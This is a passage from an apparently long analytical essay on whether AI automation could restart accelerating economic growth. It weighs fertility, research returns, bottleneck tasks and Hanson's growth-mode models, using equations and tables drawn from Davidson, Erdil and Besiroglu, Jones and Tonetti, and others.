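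Another way to test the explanation is to see how much Roodman's model, which has no demographic transition, overpredicts output. Actual GWP for 1990 to 2019 lies between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions, so 70% to 80% of the predicted values were higher. For France, Roodman's example of a leading economy, income per head mostly lies between the 20th and 35th percentiles after 1870.

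A single result at the 25th percentile would be unremarkable, but repeated misses on the same side are stronger evidence. If the results were independent, four in a row below the 30th percentile would happen less than once in a hundred times. They are not fully independent, because one lasting change can affect several decades, but the fertility explanation proposes such a change. The misses show that growth was slower than the loop predicts, but not why.

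### Was fertility the decisive change?

Davidson used counterfactuals to argue that falling fertility ended the acceleration. In several growth models, if population had kept rising with output, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, even with ideas becoming harder to find as quickly as modern data suggest. In the same models, the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had become harder to find much more slowly.

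This argument holds only for some values of φ. In Kremer's example of an economy with capital, growth accelerates for any φ above −9 if population rises with output and λ is 1. If population is instead fixed, people spend constant shares of output on machines and research, and the capital share is 0.3, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43%, because people also build more machines. Research spending also rises by 1.43%, while the next improvement becomes (1 − φ)% harder. Growth therefore accelerates only if 1.43 is greater than 1 − φ, which means φ must be above −0.43.

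For any φ between −9 and −0.43, the link from output to population determines whether growth accelerates. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of −2.1 is well inside this range, as is the −3 that Roodman obtained when he measured research effort by spending. If φ were above −0.43, growth should have continued to accelerate after birth rates fell.

The lower limit depends heavily on land's share. With a land share of one third and no capital, a value of −2.1 would be too low for growth to accelerate, regardless of birth rates. Industrial economies depend much less on land than ancient farming did, which favours Davidson's conclusion for the twentieth century.

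Human biology also limits how fast a population can grow. Jones's earlier paper cites historical maximum birth rates of about 5 births a year per 100 people. Even with no deaths, a population could therefore grow by only about 5% a year, however much food it had. Had birth rates stayed high, growth would probably have sped up for longer, but the biological limit on births would eventually have stopped the acceleration. With φ at −2 and λ at 1, a 5% annual increase in the number of researchers would sustain technological growth of only about 1.7% a year.

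If the fertility explanation is right, AI workers could restart the acceleration, and birth rates would not limit how fast their number could grow.

### Other explanations

Growth may have stopped accelerating because research itself changed, with φ falling around 1900. A constant φ, even one as low as −2.1, cannot explain the shift to steady growth, because the same difficulty would have been present before. Bloom and colleagues' aggregate data begin in 1930, so they cannot show whether φ fell around 1900. If it fell sharply and stays low, AI researchers would add less to growth than the historical record suggests, and a low enough value would prevent acceleration. Davidson thinks φ could also rise again, for example if AI made human researchers more productive.

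Chance is a weaker explanation for the slowdown, because higher output no longer leads to faster population growth. The richest countries now have some of the slowest-growing populations. Roodman's model does include random shocks, and a run of bad ones could hold growth below the curve for decades. If that explains the slowdown, the old curve still applies, and growth could speed up again without AI.

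The economist Pietro Peretto proposed that markets keep growth steady. In his 2020 model, as Davidson describes it, higher profits attract new firms, which spread research spending more thinly and keep growth exponential. If the number of firms were fixed, larger research budgets would make growth accelerate. If this mechanism also worked in an economy run by AI, more AI researchers might lead to more firms without making growth accelerate. Davidson objects that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, while many industries have become more concentrated, but he accepts that some other stabilising force might exist.

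The single-step reading of history attributes the slowdown to the end of the industrial transition. Falling birth rates can also explain why growth stopped accelerating, but unlike the single-step reading, they cannot explain why it rose so abruptly in the nineteenth century. If the single-step reading is right, replacing human workers with AI would not restart an old acceleration, because the industrial transition, rather than the ideas feedback loop, raised the growth rate.

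## How AI workers could close the loop again

AI could restore the link from output to workers that falling birth rates broke. Davidson describes an extreme case in which a company announces robots that do any job a person can do, at a lower cost. Labour would then have two sources:

total labour = human labour + AI labour

Output can buy AI labour, so total labour would rise with output even if the human population stayed the same. More AI workers would have more ideas, those ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for still more AI workers.

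Davidson asks whether his argument, like many forecasts of sudden prosperity, assumes that "this time is different". It does in part, because research on AI would have to pay off far better than the average research of the past century. But it also relies on history repeating itself, since he expects that "this time will be the same" once labour grows with output again.

This appeal to history relies on poor evidence that the loop sped up growth before industrialization. However, growth theory gives reasons, independent of the ancient record, to expect faster growth. The strength of those reasons depends on which kinds of work the machines take over.

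### Automating production

Suppose machines can do all the work of producing goods, including building more machines, while technology stays the same. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, because no shortage of workers holds the new machines back:

Y = A · K

K is capital, which now includes AI workers. A stands for technology, and here it equals the output that a dollar's worth of capital produces in a year. If society invests a share s of its output, and a share δ (delta) of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by s·A·K − δ·K a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

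g = s·A − δ

Nothing on the right-hand side changes over time, so growth is exponential, though it could be slow or fast. Suppose society invests a quarter of its output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, the economy grows by about 3.3% a year, much as it does now. For 30% growth, a dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year, or $2 if capital wore out at 20% a year, as computer chips might. Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth, because the machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce.

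Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In their model, investors divide their money between AI workers and ordinary capital, while technology and the price of hardware stay the same. An AI worker that does as much as an average American worker costs c dollars to build. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

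To estimate the actual cost, they assumed that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 computing operations a second. Chips with that capacity cost about $15,000 at the time. Growth would then pass 30% if society invested at least 20% of its output, a share in line with past saving rates in Western countries and well below those in East Asia. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new AI workers lowered the growth rate only slightly.

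The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that AI software will use computing power as efficiently as the brain does. If one ignores wear, growth in the model falls to about a fifth of its previous rate when the cost of an AI worker rises tenfold. At the same saving rate, growth would be about 6% if an AI worker needed ten times the brain's computing power, and about 150% if it needed a tenth.

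The argument so far does not involve ideas, so someone who doubts that the ideas feedback loop drove ancient growth can still accept it. An economy that automated only production would move to a new, steady growth rate, as in the series version of the new-regime account.

The loop is weaker if output also depends on land or energy in fixed supply. Each additional machine then adds less than the one before, and growth fades unless technology improves. Davidson discusses a model of this kind, based on one by Robin Hanson, in which technology makes machines more productive at a steady rate. Capital earns about 40% of income today, so in the model each 1% improvement in machines raises output by about 0.67% in the long run. After full automation, with natural resources earning 10% of income and machines the other 90%, the same improvement raises output by 9%. Growth remains steady but is more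 than thirteen times as fast.

### Automating research as well

If AI systems also do research, technology no longer stays fixed or improves at a rate set from outside. With capital as the research effort, λ equal to 1 and constants left out, the equation for technology from the older models becomes

dA/dt = A^φ · K

More machines now improve technology faster, and better technology raises the output of every machine, which pays for more machines. Capital grows at about s·A when growth is fast enough for wear to matter little. Technology grows at K / A^(1−φ). If technology gets far ahead of capital, its own growth slows, and if it falls behind, its growth speeds up, so the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio. For this to happen, K must rise in proportion to A^(2−φ). Output, A·K, then rises in proportion to A^(3−φ). The growth rate is proportional to A, and therefore

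g = c · Y^B, with B = 1/(3−φ)

At Bloom and colleagues' estimate of −2.1 for φ, the curvature B is about 0.20, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 15%. B is above zero however low φ is, so growth would still accelerate, though more slowly, even if ideas became harder to find much faster than they do now.

A fixed natural resource changes this result. Let θ be the resource's share, as with land in Kremer's model, so that Y = A · K^(1−θ). One percent more machines then lowers output per machine by θ percent. To make up for this, technology has to improve by θ percent, which makes the next improvement of the same percentage θ(1−φ) percent harder. But one percent more machines also means one percent more research. Growth accelerates if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty:

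θ(1−φ) < 1

This is the same condition as in the pre-industrial model with λ equal to 1. Working through the growth rates as before gives a curvature of

B = (1 − θ(1−φ)) / (3 − φ − θ(1−φ))

| Research returns (φ) | No fixed resource | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| −2.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 | below 0 |

With φ at −2.1, growth accelerates only if θ is below about 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu derived the same limit, though they use φ for what is 1 − φ here. They consider the result a fairly strong argument for explosive growth, because models of this kind explain both distant and recent economic history reasonably well. In Davidson's version, research also needs the fixed resource, which lowers the limit to about 0.24. He assumes θ is 0.1, well below both limits.

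Nobody has measured the resource share of an automated economy. Industrial economies depend much less on land than farming societies did, which suggests a low value. But an economy of AI workers would need a lot of energy and metal, and as machines and software became cheaper, these resources might make up a growing share of all costs. People can open mines and build power stations, so the supply of resources is not strictly fixed, and the model may overstate the problem in the medium term.

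The AI loop has a lower curvature than the pre-industrial one. For θ = 0.1 and φ = −2.1, it is 0.14, compared with 0.69 in Kremer's equations. Kremer assumed that the population adjusts at once to the number of people that technology can feed, while machines accumulate only as fast as society pays for them out of current output. With AI, growth would therefore respond less strongly to each doubling of output than on Roodman's historical curve, which has an estimated B of 0.55, though it might start from a much higher rate.

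Davidson's robots can replace people in everything, but most of the models require less. He draws on models in which the elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace workers. If it is below 1, a fixed number of workers limits output no matter how many machines there are, while above 1, enough machines can make up for any missing worker, though the number needed may be very large. In these models, growth accelerates for plausible values of φ if the elasticity is above 1 in both production and research.

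If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth starts to accelerate when capital's share of income passes a threshold. That threshold is 75% if φ is −2 and capital's share is the same in production and research. Capital's share is now about 40%. Davidson gives this version less weight because the threshold disappears if the elasticity differs even slightly from 1.

### Automating research alone

AI may learn to do research before it can do most physical work. Suppose that people still produce all the goods, so that output is A·L with a fixed number of workers L, while machines do all the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) examined this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Doubling technology doubles output and, in time, the number of research machines, but the next doubling then takes 2^(1−φ) times as much research. Growth accelerates only if φ is above zero, in which case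 B is φ/2. With φ at −2.1, the next doubling takes 8.6 times as much research and there are only twice as many machines, so growth slows even though machines do all the research.

The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the literature on AI and growth and similarly concluded that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

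Davidson still expects automating research to lead to explosive growth. He argues that technology would improve faster for a while as machines joined the research effort, even if growth slowed later. His main reason is that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so automated researchers could turn to the jobs that people still do. Once they had automated production, growth would accelerate at any value of φ. This is plausible for office work, but automating physical work also requires designing, testing and manufacturing large numbers of robots.

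He adds that φ differs between fields. The estimate of −2.1 is for the American economy as a whole, but Bloom and colleagues found 0.8 for a measure of computer hardware performance, and another study implies 0.85 for machine learning software. Progress in hardware and software determines how many AI workers a given budget can buy. If φ is above zero in these fields, the number of AI workers can grow ever faster and then speed up research in all other fields, including those where φ is low.

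Such a loop could work through better software, without any new chips. If an improvement halves the computing power an AI system needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With φ at 0.85, the next doubling of efficiency is only 2^0.15, or 1.11, times as hard, so it takes little more than half as long. However, the 0.85 comes from research done by people. AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and better software does not double the number of those chips.

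In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled how progress in one field affects the others. In their model, automated research can overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas because better technology in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. They simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, with AI progress following recent trends. In the simulation, output became infinite (a singularity) within six years.

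Physical limits would stop a real economy long before that date. The simulation's more useful implication is that judging each sector separately can mislead, because a loop that is too weak within one sector can become strong enough when sectors support one another. The simulation assumes that AI can do all software research, including choosing which problems to work on, and that the trends behind its estimates would continue under very different conditions.

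Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three loops that could speed up AI progress. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help to manufacture more chips. The paper puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements rather than calculations, and they concern progress in AI, which need not raise economic output by a similar amount. Chip production has the best odds, but it would probably be slower to start than the software loop because it is the most physical of the three.

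### Buying workers instead of raising them

An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Births limit human population growth to about 5% a year, and children take nearly two decades to reach working age. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can copy it in hours and run the copies wherever it has free chips. All the copies start with the same skills. Davidson adds that AI workers could work much faster than humans.

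The growth of the AI workforce then depends partly on the supply of hardware, which is slow to expand because chip factories and power plants take years to build. But better software can also expand the workforce by making all existing AI workers more productive on the chips they already have, whereas better schooling mostly helps people who have yet to start work.

The link between output and the number of workers also has a different cause. Farming families had more surviving children when food was plentiful, whereas people build AI workers only if they expect to profit. An additional AI worker is worth building as long as its work earns more than its chips and electricity cost, so this cost plays a role similar to subsistence income in the Malthusian model. If AI labour became so plentiful that its price fell to this cost, investment would stop until better technology lowered the cost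 or created more valuable work.

People could also choose to invest less as they became richer, much as they once chose to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon. But AI could also make investment more profitable and concentrate wealth among people who save a lot. Whether saving would rise or fall overall is unclear, and it matters because in the simplest models growth is roughly proportional to the share of output that people invest.

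### Bottleneck tasks

People have been automating work for more than two centuries, yet growth in the leading countries has not accelerated for over a hundred years. A likely reason is that the tasks people still do limit how much automating the others can raise output. In Davidson's example, machines make bread and cheese very quickly, but if a person has to put the sandwiches together, the number of sandwiches depends on that person. Automating farming had a similar effect on whole economies. Food became cheap, people who had enough to eat spent their extra money on other things, and farming became too small a part of the economy for further improvements to matter much.

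Aghion and colleagues built a growth model on this idea. In their model, output requires many tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another. In the long run, the bottleneck tasks determine growth, however good machines become at everything else.

Suppose that all tasks are equally important and that people do all of them at first. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, so that when one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, its use rises by only half a percent relative to the other. Machines then take over some of the tasks and perform them in unlimited quantities. The table gives the largest possible rise in output, both if the displaced workers do nothing and if they all move to the remaining tasks.

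| Share of tasks automated | Highest output, displaced workers idle (start = 1) | Highest output, displaced workers move (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Automating a fixed set of tasks raises output to a higher level, but growth then falls back to the pace at which people improve at the tasks they still do. Davidson therefore calls the effect temporary. Temporary growth could still be very fast and important. At 30% a year, output would grow tenfold in almost nine years and a hundredfold in 17 to 18.

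Growth stays high only if automation continues. Under the same assumptions, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year adds about 2 percentage points to growth if displaced workers move to the tasks that are left. Growth of 30% requires automating about 12% of the remaining tasks every year. If the fraction automated each year rises, growth can accelerate even though automation is never complete. For example, machines could take on half of all tasks in the first year, two thirds of the rest in the second and three quarters of what is left in the third. People would then still be doing about 4% of tasks.

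The figures for workers who move are optimistic, because a driver or accountant who loses a job cannot immediately become a nurse. Davidson makes the same point about the model itself. There must also be enough machines. If investment cannot supply them quickly enough, the growth rate cannot rise above s·A − δ, however many tasks machines can do.

### Would any essential task remain?

Aghion and colleagues' model limits long-run growth only if people must keep doing some necessary task. Davidson doubts that such a task would last. People have a limited set of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, and machines that matched all of them would also learn any new task as quickly as people do. If AI did most intellectual work, a huge research effort could also go into automating the remaining tasks, and firms might reorganise their work to avoid them. The model cannot represent such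 reorganisation well, since adding a new task to it can only lower output.

People may want a human to do some jobs even when a machine could do them better. Davidson's examples are carers, athletes and priests. If this preference is strong enough, spending on human services would rise towards 100% of output as everything else became cheap, and growth would slow. He considers this outcome unlikely because governments and companies compete for power, and would not let their spending on resources and military technology shrink to almost nothing. A single group without the preference could also keep growing until it made up most of the world economy.

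This second reply depends on how much the groups trade and whether they can obtain resources, and the model includes neither. Even a lasting preference for human carers would not rule out a period of explosive growth. Care would at first be a small share of spending, so output of other goods could grow very fast for years before care dominated the economy.

Physical limits could also create a bottleneck in a fully automated economy. If one necessary task reaches the highest productivity that physics allows, it eventually holds back technology as a whole. Davidson accepts this, but notes that today's economy contains a vast number of tasks and that no such limit has permanently stopped productivity growth. If technology reached a ceiling, a fully automated economy could still grow at a steady rate of s·A − δ, with A at its maximum, until it ran short of physical resources.

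### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used American data to measure how bottlenecks, which they call weak links, affected past growth. They estimated that within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At that pace, the productivity of machines relative to people more than quadruples in fifty years. On this view, automating a task helps mainly because a fast-improving machine replaces a slowly improving human.

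Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar with Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation. To measure this, the two economists had to assume that firms on average automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. The figures may also change, since the March version of the paper calls its numbers preliminary. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gave a gap of at least 5 percentage points, on a slightly different measure.

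The model's forecasts are much lower than Davidson's argument might suggest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. The effect can be this small because of bottlenecks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, unlimited quantities of a task that makes up 2% of spending raise output by only about 2%, provided the people who used to do it do not move to other work.

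In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the large gains to come late. Computers can do matrix calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing and which hypotheses to test. Such tasks are weak links, and growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In the table above, automating the first half of all tasks raises output at most fourfold, while going from 90% to 99% can raise it a hundredfold.

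The model can produce fast growth even with bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical reply by the blogger Bayesian Investor, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario the economists consider, "Moore's Law Everywhere", named after the long trend of rapid improvement in computer chips. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner.

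Davidson and colleagues also included bottlenecks, and found that growth still becomes explosive if task automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the speed of automation. Farming and manufacturing took generations to mechanise, which suggests that automation will be slow. But engineers had to design most of those machines for particular tasks. An AI system that could learn new jobs as people do would not need a separate invention for each one, so the historical pace may be a poor guide to how quickly it would spread. That pace remains a reasonable guide for AI that does some parts of a job well and leaves people to check the results.

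### Limits outside the models

Growth models leave out many things that could slow an automated economy. Davidson lists regulation, the time needed to extract and transport materials, physical experiments, and the time people need to adjust to new technology. He thought the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth was less than half, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

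Some of his reasons are weaker than others. He notes that people already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year, but such businesses hire workers and buy parts from a much larger economy, which the world as a whole cannot do. He also notes that bacteria can double their numbers in ten minutes under ideal conditions. This shows that complex systems can grow quickly where food is abundant, but it is little evidence of how quickly mines or power stations could multiply. His point about incentives is stronger. A country that removed the obstacles could grow far faster than its rivals, and if its economy were large enough, this would eventually raise world growth too.

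Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. They say many critics cite physical limits or scarce inputs without calculating how much growth those limits would allow. They take regulation more seriously, since governments could restrict both the development and the use of AI. But holding growth down for long would take lasting global agreement, and falling costs would make it harder to control everyone able to train a powerful system. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson gave more than a one in three chance that robots able to do all human work would bring explosive growth.

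## Growth as a series of separate modes

Automating production without automating research would move an economy to a new, steady growth rate. According to the series version of the new-regime account, the world economy has already made two such moves, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson modelled this idea mathematically in a paper he wrote in 1998 and revised until the end of 2000.

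### Two million years of output

Hanson needed an estimate of world output for periods long before anyone recorded it. He used most of a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred income per head from population growth, because a population living near subsistence grows faster when each person has a little more to live on. Hanson measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

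He replaced the figures for dates before 10,000 BCE, which all came from one source some forty years old, with two estimates from newer studies: about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. The finished series has 54 observations. Only these two are from before 10,000 BCE, although that period makes up more than 99% of the time the series covers.

Growing from 10,000 people to half a million takes 5.6 doublings, or roughly one every 220,000 years. Growing from there to Kremer's estimate of 4 million in 10,000 BCE takes three more, at about 250,000 years each. These similar doubling times suggest steady growth, but three population estimates can't show much about what happened between them.

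The earliest estimate also relies partly on genetic evidence. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* pointed out that genetic methods measure "effective population size", which depends on genetic diversity and does not always track the number of people alive. If a tribe with better techniques wiped out another and took its land, the total population could grow while the effective population shrank. Garfinkel expects that growth before farming was especially irregular, because he thinks human evolution and changes in climate caused most of it.

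### Adding exponentials together

The simplest way to model a series of modes is to treat the economy as a sum of parts, each growing at its own constant rate:

Y = a₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each T is the doubling time of one part, and each a is that part's size at time zero. The growth rate of the whole is the average of the parts' rates, weighted by their size. A fast-growing part hardly affects the total while it is small. Once it has overtaken the others, the whole economy grows at roughly that part's rate.

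Hanson found that a sum of four parts fitted the series with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Three of the parts, with doubling times of 230,000, 860 and 15 years, correspond to foraging, farming and industry. The fourth doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson could not match it to any known way of living. He suspected that it appeared only because a simple sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. Without the fourth part, the fit was visibly much worse.

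### Sharp and smooth transitions

He therefore tried a formula that allows each transition to be sudden or gradual. If x is what the economy would produce under the old mode and y what it would produce under the new one, total output is

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. When a is 1, it is the simple sum. When a is very large, output is almost equal to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly. The closer a is to zero, the longer the transition takes. With three modes, this function fits slightly better than the sum of four exponentials and has the same number of free parameters. The table gives the results from the May 2000 version, with Hanson's doublings converted into multiples.

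| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth compared with previous mode | Rise in output due to the mode | Value of a on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | – | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times as fast | about 480-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times as fast | about 190-fold | 2.4 |
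| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times as fast | at least 590-fold | 0.094 |

The first row describes the largest brain size of any animal, which is not a kind of output. Hanson included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until an animal had hands and a large enough brain.

The parameter a determines how long a transition lasts. In the CES formula, the growth rate is again an average of the two modes' rates, but the new mode's weight relative to the old one's is (y/x)^a. With the values in the table, farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and industry's takes about 430 years. The transition to industry takes fewer years but is much smoother relative to the new mode's growth rate, since industrial output would double almost seventy times in that period, while farming output would double fewer than three times during the transition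 to farming.

Hanson attributes the difference to how the old and new ways of producing affected each other. Foragers and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so more farming meant less foraging. Farmers grew in number alongside foragers for several millennia before coming to dominate. Industry and farming instead helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farmers with better tools. Growth therefore depended on both for a long time.

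Hanson acknowledges a difficulty with this explanation. In his formula, industry overtakes the old mode only in 2020, so much of the modern economy outside farming would have to belong to the "old" mode. The formula also implies that growth should still be rising towards industry's own rate of 11.6% a year. With the values in the table, it predicts that output would rise about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. The sum of four exponentials predicts a rise of about 2.4-fold. Roodman's hyperbolic curve also overestimates recent growth.

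### Extrapolating to another mode

To estimate the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumed that the jumps between modes are random draws from one unchanging distribution, so past jumps indicate how large the next one might be. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

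The forecast's precision comes largely from the choice of formula. In the sum of four exponentials, the term with a 58-year doubling time splits the arrival of industry into two smaller jumps, and the same procedure then forecasts a doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth. The two formulas fit the past almost equally well, but their forecast doubling times range from less than two weeks to four years.

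Even within the CES version, the result depends heavily on industry's doubling time. This number affects the forecast twice, because it is both the starting point for the next jump and the end point of the last one. If the next jump is as large as the last, doubling industry's doubling time makes the next mode four times slower:

| Doubling time of industry | Yearly growth of industry | Doubling time of the next mode |
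|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES version) | 11.6% | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (sum of exponentials) | 4.7% | 3 months |
| 23 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% | 7 months |

The forecast of two weeks starts from a growth rate of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never come close to reaching. All three rows still imply explosive growth.

Hanson's own forecasts also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short message announcing the first results, Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 version gives a doubling time of weeks, and the abstract of the December 2000 version gives "days, not years". A later version, quoted in Cold Takes, gives "roughly two weeks or less". The longest doubling time he expected fell from four years in 1998 to about two weeks in the CES version of 2000, while the shortest, which was already only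 one month in 1998, changed much less.

He also tested the method by leaving out the twentieth century. With data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials gave a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES version, which he preferred, gave only a 22-fold rise. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the earlier 6.3, but it placed the transition forty years later. Hanson concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. The test only partly supports this, because two similar estimates of the doubling time do not show that the economy will ever grow that fast.

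If modes kept following one another, growth would be effectively hyperbolic. In the CES table, growth in each new mode is 140 to 250 times as fast as in the one before, while output rises a few hundredfold between jumps. Joining the steps with a smooth curve gives a curvature B of about 0.9, well above Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Each mode would also be far shorter than the last, so an endless series would fit into a finite time. Roodman noted of Hanson's paper that such a series would end in a singularity. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series, and expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

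### What could start a new mode?

The sum of exponentials can describe how a growth mode takes over, but it does not explain how one begins. Taken literally, it implies that industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago but was too small to notice. Roodman objects to this reading. If industry had always doubled every 15 years, its size in the year 1000 would have been about a billion-billionth of its 1903 size, far too small to employ one person.

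Hanson suggested that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. A village can't support a scientific society, for example, however clever its inhabitants are. In another version, a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new mode, so it is more likely to succeed. Population and output matter in both versions, as they do in the ideas feedback loop, because a larger economy would reach the next mode sooner. But growth would not speed up until then.

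Hanson also looked for activities that were already growing at industrial speed before industry took over. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750 onwards. At the start of that period, world output took around a century to double. He tentatively suggested that the industrial mode might be based on networks of specialists sharing knowledge. Farming societies had spread knowledge more slowly, mostly by passing seeds and objects between neighbours.

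For the next mode, the obvious candidate is machines that can do human work. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 2001) examines this possibility with an otherwise ordinary growth model:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how much each input contributes to output. Labour includes machines intelligent enough to replace people, as in the other models of AI workers. These machines become worth building once computers are cheap enough.

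General technology improves at a fixed rate a, the human population grows at a rate h, and computer prices fall at a rate p. In the long run, output grows at

g = (a + α·h + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years. With these values, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. When machines can do all human work, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, and growth rises to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months. The numerator becomes five times as large, because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper as well. The denominator falls by about half, because people can use the additional output to buy more of almost every input.

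A change in parameters causes the new mode. Growth does not keep accelerating, because technology improves at the same rate however much the economy produces. More output buys more machine workers, but diminishing returns keep this loop from speeding up growth indefinitely. If people insisted on human workers for some jobs, so that α fell only to 0.05, output would double every 27 months.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. General technology gets better as the economy produces more, and computers get cheaper as people make more of them. He set the strength of these effects so that the model again matched today's growth. Reducing α from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 0.24 made growth accelerate without limit. In the version with fixed technological progress, the reduction to 0.241 shortened the doubling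 time only to 14 years.

Machines that replace human labour can therefore start either a new mode or a loop that keeps accelerating, depending on whether technology responds to output. Estimates from the version in which it does respond call for caution because they are extremely sensitive. With Hanson's parameters, lowering labour's exponent by 0.01, or 4% of its value, is enough to produce runaway growth. He used fixed technological progress for his main results because he wanted conservative estimates. Those results are not conservative in every respect, since he also assumed that machines never wear out, that factories can build them instantly, and that computer prices keep falling at the pace of the 1990s.

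One way to build such machines is to copy human minds. An emulated mind, which Hanson at first called an "upload", is a computer simulation of the connections between neurons in a particular person's brain. If the simulation is accurate enough, it can do any mental work that person could do. Hanson developed the idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which emulated minds do nearly all the work. Because factories can make workers as well as machines, growth depends mainly on how quickly the economy can copy its own factories and workforce. This feedback loop within the new mode runs through production, so it can give fast, steady growth even if new ideas arrive no faster than the economy grows.

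The economist Jakub Growiec explains new growth modes by dividing production into hardware and software. Hardware is everything that performs physical actions, including human muscles, and software is everything that provides instructions, including human thought. Production needs both, and neither substitutes well for the other, but machines can replace people within each group. The Industrial Revolution replaced muscles with engines, so hardware could grow with output, but people still had to provide the instructions. Growth then depended on how many people there were and how much they knew.

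Computer programs that can think as people do would remove that limit. By replacing human thinking, they would let both groups of inputs grow with output, which would open a new loop of accumulation. If people still had to do some essential part of the thinking, that part would be a bottleneck, so software would remain scarce and the old limit would still apply.

### A single step

*Malthus to Solow*, a paper by the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott that first appeared in 1998, models the Industrial Revolution as a switch between two ways of producing. Farming needs land, while industry needs only labour and capital. The industrial method is available from the beginning, but at first it is too unproductive for a factory to pay the going wage. Its productivity improves steadily until factories become profitable, and workers then move into them.

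Suppose farming techniques improve by 0.1% a year and land's share of output is 0.3. At subsistence, the population grows by 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33% a year, and income per head stays the same. Now suppose industrial techniques improve by 1.2% a year and capital's share is 0.4. Income per head in an industrial economy then grows by 1.2 / (1 − 0.4), or 2% a year. Because factories need hardly any land, a growing population no longer cancels out the gains from better techniques.

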